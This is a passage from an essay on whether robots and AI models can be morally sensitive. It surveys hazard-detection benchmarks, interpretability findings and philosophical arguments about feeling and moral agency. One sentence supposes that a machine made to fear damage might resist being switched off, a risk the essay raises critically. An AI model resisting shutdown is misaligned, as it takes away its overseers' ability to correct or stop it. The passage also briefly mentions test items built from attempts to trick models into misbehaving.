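The small models that Chen and colleagues trained describe what would happen to people before giving a verdict, which is close to the order the sensitivity-first approach recommends. But they learned to do this from explanations of verdicts that others had already reached. Human annotators had recorded the moral foundations and the verdict for each remark, and a DeepSeek model then wrote explanations of why these were correct. This is bottom-up learning with a moral theory added, although it does make the models state what they have noticed.

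Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings) and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The routine for implied meanings used 23,600 examples from a collection of moral dialogues, and the one for offensive language used 2,000. The tests used different material, including 420 examples based on attempts to trick a model into misbehaving and questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In an example from the project's documentation page, *Moral Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a man and a woman arrive at a domestic violence centre. Someone asks which of them provides counselling, and the reply is that the man does. A good correction would say there isn't enough information to tell.

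Chen and colleagues report that their method corrected replies better than direct prompting, ordinary step-by-step reasoning or plain training on the same examples. For the stereotype questions, the main measure was whether another AI model still classified the revised reply as biased. A model could do well on this measure by learning to answer "there isn't enough information" whenever a question mentions two people. Chen and colleagues ran further experiments on such shortcuts and conclude that the improvement came from reasoning about implied meanings.

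At test time, the model receives only the conversation and the reply, without a verdict. But its task is always to diagnose a reply it is given. A model that does this well could still fail to notice, while booking a patient's transport, that the patient does not understand where she is going.

### Recognising danger when someone asks

Robots have to find moral features in images and sound as well as in text. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test part of this ability, using hospital reports of real injuries. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both gave the desired answer about 90 per cent of the time on the first set of injury questions.

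*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder version with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with limits on what a robot can do. One scenario comes from a report about a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity, and judge whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.

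GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury in an average of 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios. They were worse at judging actions. The top scores were 74 per cent for how an action would affect the risk and 66 per cent for how severe the injury would then be. Jindal and colleagues report that GPT-5 was 40 per cent less accurate at recognising the risk in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27 per cent less accurate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less. Google DeepMind's own software generated the videos, which may have favoured Gemini.

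In the image tests, models had to point to objects that a robot could handle within its limits. Even the best model pointed to a forbidden object, such as a box too heavy for the robot to lift safely, in 38.6 per cent of cases.

*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between text and images. It tested how well seven vision-language models, which accept both, identified hazards in chemistry and other laboratories. The models did much better with a written account of the objects and their arrangement than with the image alone. Apparently, they could recognize hazards from a description but often missed them in an image. Training two models to write out the structure of the scene before looking for hazards improved their results on images alone. This is some of the best evidence for making detection an explicit step, as Greenberg's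 harm ontology does.

A multiple-choice question about injuries alerts the model that somebody may get hurt, but a delivery robot needs to recognise the danger without that cue while doing another task, such as working out where to leave its box.

The latest results from Google DeepMind come closer to this. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model, which was released in July 2026 and plans a robot's actions, can halt a humanoid robot when a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear. They say it beats its predecessor and other leading models on tests of detecting nearby people and following safety instructions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

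These are the developer's own claims. Stopping for a nearby person is also the sort of behaviour critics call ordinary safety engineering, and it wouldn't help the man with no water. The accompanying model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare.

### Warning of danger without a question

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sports to Safety*, measured how much difference the question makes. They collected 2,440 sports videos with an accident and 448 without. They cut each accident video at the first visible sign of trouble, such as a gymnast tilting in the air above a trampoline, and each safe video at its most energetic moment. Some prompts asked the model whether there was any danger. Others asked it to describe the situation and say what most needed attention, which is not completely neutral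 but doesn't mention danger.

The table gives the percentage of clips in which a model warned of a hazard. A good detector would warn often before accidents and rarely in safe clips.

| Model | Asked about danger: accident clips | Asked about danger: safe clips | Neutral prompt: accident clips | Neutral prompt: safe clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 88 | 88 | 59 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 59 | 64 | 28 |
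| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43 | 33 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training on the videos | 95 | 24 | 84 | 20 |

When the prompt mentioned danger, Doubao-Seed-1.8 warned just as often in safe clips as in those that led to an accident, so its warnings didn't help tell the two apart. With the neutral prompt, it gave fewer warnings, but they were much more informative. The same was true of GPT-5. A test that asked about danger and used only accident videos would have made Doubao look better than GPT-5 at detecting danger, even though most of its apparent sensitivity was a reaction to the question.

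With the neutral prompt, GPT-5 and Doubao, both general-purpose models, noticed many hazards without being asked about danger. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, did not. But when given the earliest clips with this prompt, GPT-5 and Doubao each identified the actual cause only 27 per cent of the time. A robot that detects danger without knowing its cause can stop, but it can't tell the gymnast what to do.

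With the neutral prompt, training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of warnings before accidents from 9 to 84 per cent, and the share of clips in which it identified the cause from 2 to 32 per cent. False alarms also rose, from 9 to 20 per cent. These false-alarm figures appear to cover all 448 safe videos, most of which the model had seen in training, so its performance on new ones may be worse. Qiu and colleagues also tested the model on the same 14 sports it had trained on, so we don't know whether it would notice a danger outside sport, such as a patient about to slip.

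*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a task more like a robot's. The models watched 740 videos of driving, healthcare, daily life and industrial work, a few seconds at a time, and repeatedly decided whether to warn. In one video, an infant begins to climb a crib rail about eight seconds before falling out. On the strictest measure, a model succeeded only if its first warning came after the danger became visible, left at least a second to act, and named the right source.

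The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this in 20.0 per cent of the accident videos, although it gave some warning before the accident in 93.6 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 14.3 and 80.2 per cent, and it gave at least one warning in 46.7 per cent of the videos where nothing happened. In general, the models that caught more dangers also raised more false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found that when a well-timed warning had the wrong explanation, the model had usually identified the wrong object. One model warned of a pedestrian on a crossing when the danger was a grey car running a red light.

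The measure is harsh, because a model decided about three times a second whether to give a warning, and a single false one made the whole video count as a false alarm. But Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per uneventful driving video, which is far more than an occasional slip. With home and surveillance cameras, its first warning came at the right time in 56.2 per cent of accident videos, compared with 6.2 per cent for driving. It raised false alarms in 22.7 per cent of the other home and surveillance videos, compared with 81.9 per cent for driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home usually looks unusual, whereas traffic looks much the same just before a collision as at any other time. If so, the models are partly detecting unusual events instead of harm. Such a detector would work poorly in a hospital, where much of what looks alarming is treatment and a neglected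 patient can look normal.

In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of household hazards, the small open model InternVL3.5-8B outperformed GPT-5.1 overall, and the top models often warned too early. General capability therefore does not reliably predict how well a model notices danger.

### Does general training already supply moral sensitivity?

These results challenge the sensitivity-first approach. GPT-5 recognised most of the injuries in written scenarios and many emerging hazards in video without being given a catalogue of harms. If training on large amounts of text and images produces this ability as a by-product, engineers may not need to build a separate harm detector first. They could start with a general model and fix its weaknesses at detecting harm.

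*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) searched 14 models for an ability to detect moral content. It found attention heads (components that pass information between the words of a text) that the models relied on when processing such content. These heads mattered about as much when the prompt asked no question as when it asked one, which we would expect if general training had produced a kind of moral detection that works unprompted. The evidence is weaker for choices between two options, because only some of the models needed the heads to make them.

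The same work shows how easily researchers could mistake a detector of the word "morally" for a moral detector. A second method found patterns of activity that seemed to represent moral content. But these patterns responded almost as strongly to "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a real moral scenario, and they stopped responding to moral scenarios when the word "morally" was missing. This may be a fault of the search method and not of the models. Still, an engineer who used the patterns to detect harm would miss harmful scenarios that lacked the word and flag harmless sentences that contained it.

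The case for building moral sensitivity first looks weak for machines that start from a large general model, since Qwen3-VL-8B, the most successful example, learned to give unprompted warnings after its general training. There is a much stronger case for training and testing moral sensitivity separately. A developer who measured only verdicts would not discover that the same models could recognise an injury in writing and miss it in a video, or that a single question about danger could make a poor detector look excellent.

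This may not fully apply to the newest systems. The experiment with hidden moral features used models from 2024 and early 2025. The newest models Qiu and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1.8, and the leading models in Zhao and colleagues' study were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All of the developers have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published results for them on the same tests. The stronger models could well score higher, but in these experiments greater sensitivity often came with more false alarms.

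The video tests also cover only accidents, so they do not show whether a model would notice that a patient has had nothing to drink, that a visitor is humiliating him, or that he agreed to a procedure he did not understand. To build a benchmark for the thirsty patient, designers would have to think of thirst, collect hours of uneventful footage, and write instructions that never mention harm.

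## Can a machine without feelings or a human life be morally sensitive?

Suppose designers built such a benchmark, and a delivery robot noticed thirsty patients as reliably as a good nurse does. Some philosophers would still not call the robot morally sensitive, either because it takes no part in human life or because it can't feel anything.

### Sharing a form of life

In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Graff builds on McDowell and philosophers with a similar outlook. His argument has four steps:

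1. Moral competence, the ability to reach right decisions in many kinds of situation, requires moral sensitivity.
2. Moral sensitivity reveals features that can be unique to a situation, and a machine with fixed rules is too rigid to respond to them.
3. A machine that learns from examples may generalise from them wrongly, because it lacks what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a "form of life".
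4. Machines of either kind are therefore unlikely to become fully competent, though they may still serve in restricted areas of public morality.

Graff defines moral sensitivity as an "uncodified, practical skill" of recognising which features of a situation are morally relevant, and how. In *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, Florka quotes this definition and reports some consensus in machine ethics that moral agents need the skill.

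Step 3 relies on any set of examples fitting more than one rule. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, does so correctly up to 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, believing that he is going on in the same way. Most pupils go on as the teacher intended because people share needs, reactions and ways of doing things. This shared background is roughly what Wittgenstein meant by a form of life. On the ward, staff might praise the robot whenever it wakes a patient whose lunch has arrived. The robot might then wake a man for lunch when he has just fallen asleep after a night of pain. A new porter who had seen the same examples would probably let him sleep, because she knows what it is like to need sleep.

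Language models make this step harder to assess, because they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who do share a form of life. Florka says that machines trained on examples have so far failed to generalise the way human moral judgment does. His claim is doubtful for verdicts on written cases, where recent models do about as well as the public, but more plausible for finding the relevant features. He suggests that machines may need to interact physically with the world to acquire the necessary concepts. If empathy is part of how humans develop moral sensitivity, machines may also need experiences like ours.

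Graff's conclusion doesn't count directly against building a machine that has only detectors for harm and persons, since nobody claims full moral competence for it. But the machine would also lack moral sensitivity in his sense, because its designers have already decided that needles and bare hands are relevant and it only has to find them.

The detectors can still generalise wrongly. This should be a minor problem for detecting physical injury, but recognising a humiliating joke depends on the kind of shared background that Graff thinks machines lack.

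His concession about public morality would leave a hospital robot some moral tasks. Rules about who may enter an isolation room might count as public morality, since the hospital writes them down and applies them to everyone, but knowing when to keep quiet beside a dying man probably would not.

### The argument from sentience

Véliz (2021) bases her objection in *Moral zombies* on feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a person that behaves exactly like them but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak and insult its neighbours without ever feeling pain, guilt or sympathy. Véliz accepts that it could do a great deal of good and harm, but argues that it would not be a moral agent. A hurricane can also do harm, and nobody regards it as an agent. She argues that algorithms are like moral zombies in some respects,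 since they help to decide who gets a job or goes to prison and feel nothing about it.

Véliz starts from the idea that moral agents respond to reasons. She describes a robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. The woman's struggle is not a reason for the robot, because it has no wish to relieve her arms and no idea how aching arms feel. It is only following an instruction. Véliz holds that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is like. People need to have felt some pain, but not every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. For a machine that has felt none, values are "items on a list", perhaps each with a number for its importance. Véliz concludes that such a machine can't value anything, act for moral reasons or deserve praise or blame.

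Véliz thinks greater intelligence would not help. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, but they have no moral convictions of their own. Because psychopaths do feel pain, she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. She cites evidence that psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain tend to be more callous. This fits her view, but the correlation comes from people who all have some feelings, so it is weak evidence about machines without any.

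### Responsibility and detection

Véliz is most convincing about responsibility. In one of her examples, algorithms find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. They look for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose internet searches suggest post-traumatic stress. Punishing the software would achieve nothing, and blaming it would let the people who designed and used it escape responsibility.

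These algorithms are also good at detecting vulnerable people, which is how they do harm. A harm detector could be just as useful to someone looking for people to exploit. This supports Véliz's claim that detecting vulnerability is different from caring about it, but it also shows that a machine can detect vulnerability without feeling anything.

Véliz nevertheless argues that nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, so she rejects Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents and full ones, which are also conscious. In her view, a machine that feels nothing has to rely on proxies. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but it would then refuse to vaccinate children. Even with an exception for vaccines, the robot would fail in the next case that nobody had foreseen.

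The vaccination example shows a fault in the rule, since the child's crying is a sign of real distress and the robot was right to register it. People rely on proxies too. A nurse can't feel her patient's pain and infers it from his wince. Her own experience of pain may help her in unusual cases, such as a man who hides his pain by joking, so sentience could well make someone a better detector. Researchers can test whether a machine can reach the same accuracy by other means, and Véliz's argument about moral understanding doesn't settle that question.

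### Moral agents that feel nothing

The philosopher Jen Semler, whose doctorate Véliz co-supervised, thinks a moral agent need not be conscious. According to a summary by the research group MINT Lab, she holds that moral agency requires four capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that a being could have all four without any conscious experience. Some philosophers regard companies as moral agents, although a company has no experiences of its own. Véliz could answer that companies are made up of people who have experiences.

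They disagree about possible machines. Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. She also distinguishes deontic moral agents, which can act wrongly, from responsible moral agents, which can also be responsible for what they do. A future machine might therefore do wrong without being to blame, as we might say of a small child. A detector alone would not make a machine either kind of agent.

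Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, rejects "Indifference", the view that we should never prefer a conscious moral agent to one that isn't conscious. An argument for Indifference is that a hospital would have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors to make a moral decision. If engineers eventually built a machine with all four capacities but no feelings, preferring a human doctor to the machine could then look like prejudice in favour of our own species.

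Semler's argument rests on two differences between humans and the machine that follow from the machine's lack of consciousness. Human moral agents are also moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for their own sake, and the machine is not. Humans also feel emotions, while the machine has at most states that play a similar role. Semler doesn't claim that humans make better moral decisions, but she thinks these differences matter where a decision involves relationships or certain forms of responsibility. Deciding which room to clean first doesn't require feelings, but families deciding whether to end a patient's treatment may want a doctor who feels the weight of the decision.

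A defender of Indifference could answer that a machine that made fewer mistakes would often be the better choice. But we can have some reason to prefer a human even when we have a stronger reason to prefer the machine. Semler goes further and holds that letting the machine decide is sometimes impermissible.

In her thesis, Semler objects to delegating moral decisions to existing AI systems, even when their output is accurate, because delegation replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. A robot that reports a thirsty patient to a nurse avoids the objection, since the nurse decides what to do. Her view is less clear about a robot that steers round an occupied bed. If every movement that could hurt someone involves a moral decision, her objection would rule out any robot working unsupervised on a ward.

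### Grounding morality in a robot's body

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, accept that rules from outside are a poor basis for morality, but think that a robot could develop values of its own. In their main example, a robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out. They want it to feel something like anger or compassion, reproach the attacker and perhaps intervene. They think this would require seven abilities:

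1. The robot has a simulated physiology, with internal variables and simulated hormones, which makes some things good or bad for the robot itself.
2. It develops through contact with people, as a child does, and takes on their values.
3. It has simple emotions. Hope and fear are expectations of good and bad events, and frustration and relief follow when those events don't happen. Pride is the expectation of praise, and shame the expectation of blame.
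4. It learns by watching others. When the victim cries out, the robot gives hitting a lower value, as if it had done the hitting itself.
5. It works out from the way things move who caused what.
6. It remembers the outcomes of actions, so it can look for an action that will produce the outcome it wants.
7. It infers other agents' goals by finding the goal that best explains their movements.

The robot's emotions are numbers, and it values an event by adding its hope and relief and subtracting its fear and frustration. The result guides its actions as a reward does in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. To empathize, the robot uses a model of its own reactions to predict the victim's, and reproduces the predicted reaction in its own emotional system. It shows compassion when it then chooses an action that will help.

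Balkenius and colleagues did not build the complete system, though other researchers had worked on some of its parts, such as simulated hormones and software that recognises facial expressions. Their paper outlines the design and reports no experiment, so its claim that such a robot would be a true moral agent within the scope of its experience is untested. Véliz would also want to know whether the robot felt its simulated hormones, and nothing in the design shows that it would.

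Learning by watching could also go wrong. Balkenius and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which children who had seen someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A robot might learn from the hitting example that people hit each other. Balkenius and colleagues leave open whether the robot should think less of the victim for being someone who gets hit, or more of her to compensate. If the robot watched the nurse give an injection and saw the man wince, it would at first learn that injections are bad. It could correct this only after it understood the nurse's goal.

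Balkenius and colleagues admit that their robot would acquire the morality of the people who raised it, whether or not they were good models. It could not easily learn why flying a flag upside down might be terrible, since that requires understanding what the flag means to people. They expect their robots to live in a world of experience similar to ours, but the flag's meaning is an example of what Graff thinks a machine without a human form of life would miss.

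### Machines that could come to harm

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing suitable responses, and that this neglect of feeling promotes sociopathic behaviour. A summary from the University of Southern California (USC Dornsife) adds that human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves, while AI is not inhibited by pain or a fear of death. The researchers propose making AI artificially vulnerable, so that things can go badly for the machine too.

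Kingson Man, a co-author of the 2023 paper, later helped test part of this idea in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, used reinforcement learning to train simple agents to keep their own energy near a target. In the first experiment, only one of two agents could reach food. At each step it could eat or pass food to its partner, and the run ended if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row. The experiment compared four versions of the agent that could reach food. In two of them, half of the partner's energy deficit counted as the agent's own.

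| Version | Observes its partner's energy | Partner's deficit counts as its own | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the partner needs it |

The agent with cognitive empathy detected its partner's need perfectly but let the partner starve. This confirms that an agent also needs a goal or rule before detection leads it to help. Detection still mattered, because agents that had the motive to help but couldn't detect need wasted food on a partner that had enough.

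In a further experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It first learned how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy, then applied this to the partner. In a version where the agent also had to carry the food, pairs survived on average for about 2,600 to 2,800 steps with full empathy, about 2,100 with affective empathy and about 350 with cognitive empathy. However, both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way. A robot does not share a patient's expressions, so it could not learn what a wince means by monitoring its own battery.

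Yoshida and Man describe the helping as emergent, but they designed the agent to reduce its partner's need as well as its own. They did not test an agent that had no needs of its own and only its partner's to reduce. The experiments therefore show that coupling can motivate help, but they do not show that the helper must be vulnerable.

One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that vulnerability leads to care. In a third environment, both agents could move and find food, but an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it. Each agent would therefore have benefited if both learned to help, but without the coupling they still didn't. These agents were very simple, and more capable ones might have learned to.

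*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) cites the coupling result in support of a more ambitious theory. In this theory, a machine that can be permanently damaged has to maintain itself, and over a long period it does this best by keeping many options open. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the machine often benefits from protecting those agents. It may also come to treat agents that coordinate reliably with it as extensions of itself. The paper reports no new experiments.

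On this account, the machine cares most about those who are useful to it or work well with it. A confused patient near the end of his life needs care more than anyone else on the ward, but he is not useful to the machine and does not work well with it. An engineer could follow Yoshida and Man's approach and couple the machine's needs directly to the patient's, but the care would then come from the engineer's choice, not the machine's vulnerability.

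A machine that wants to survive might also resist anyone who tries to switch it off. The 2025 paper acknowledges this risk but argues that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. That may be true, but it is a poor reason to make less powerful machines, such as delivery robots, fear death.

If the proposal succeeded completely and the robot really felt pain, it would meet Véliz's basic requirement, but the hospital would then have to look after the robot too. *Artificial consciousness*, an overview of research on ethics and machine consciousness, describes Asada's attempt to simulate pain in a robot and give it a basis for empathy. It also reports Metzinger's proposal for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer.

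### Practices and limited computing power

Jakob Stenseke, whom Balkenius co-supervised, is less concerned with giving a machine feelings. In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will work. Those practices also have non-moral aspects. A hospital robot's designers would need to know when the nurses change shifts as well as what the nurses owe their patients. This partly addresses Graff's worry, because the robot would only have to fit into one small part of human life.

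Stenseke also examines how computing resources limit ethical decisions. If 30 yes-or-no facts could each affect whether an action was right, there would be more than a billion combinations, and a robot passing a bed in a few seconds could not check them all. Humans can't either, so this limit doesn't count against machines in particular. It is a reason to restrict a detector to a few features that often matter, even though it will then miss some of the unusual ones that interest Graff.

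Stenseke proposes connecting two approaches to moral agency that usually compete. Véliz and Semler take a capacity-based approach, asking what internal capacities a machine needs to be a moral agent. A practice-based approach looks at how people treat one another as moral agents, for example by expecting explanations and holding each other to account. Stenseke joins the two in a paper that was unpublished when he submitted the thesis, and its title describes moral agency as something that agents construct together. On such a view, a robot's place in the life of the ward could matter as well as its internal design.

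### What a detector could be credited with

Suppose a robot reports to the nurse that the man by the window has had no water since morning. It has no feelings, no needs and no goal beyond reporting accurately. The views discussed here would differ over how to describe what it did.

| View | What the robot could be credited with | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Graff | Finding a feature that its designers had marked as relevant | The skill of recognising what is relevant in a new situation |
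| Véliz | An effect on the patient's welfare | Understanding of thirst, and any responsibility for the report |
| Semler | Useful information for a moral agent, and perhaps minimal moral competence | Moral understanding, though not because it lacks feelings |
| Balkenius and colleagues | Part of the perception that a moral robot needs | Values of its own that would make the man's thirst bad from its point of view |
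| Christov-Moore and colleagues | Cognitive empathy at most | Any motive to help |
| Stenseke | Perhaps a useful role in the ward's practices | Probably some of the capacities that moral agency also requires |

None of these views implies that the report is false or that the nurse should ignore it. One contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) thinks that critics of such machines have shown how to see them as "morally sensitive autonomous tools", whose morality depends entirely on people. Véliz would accept calling them tools, but Graff would probably object to calling them morally sensitive.
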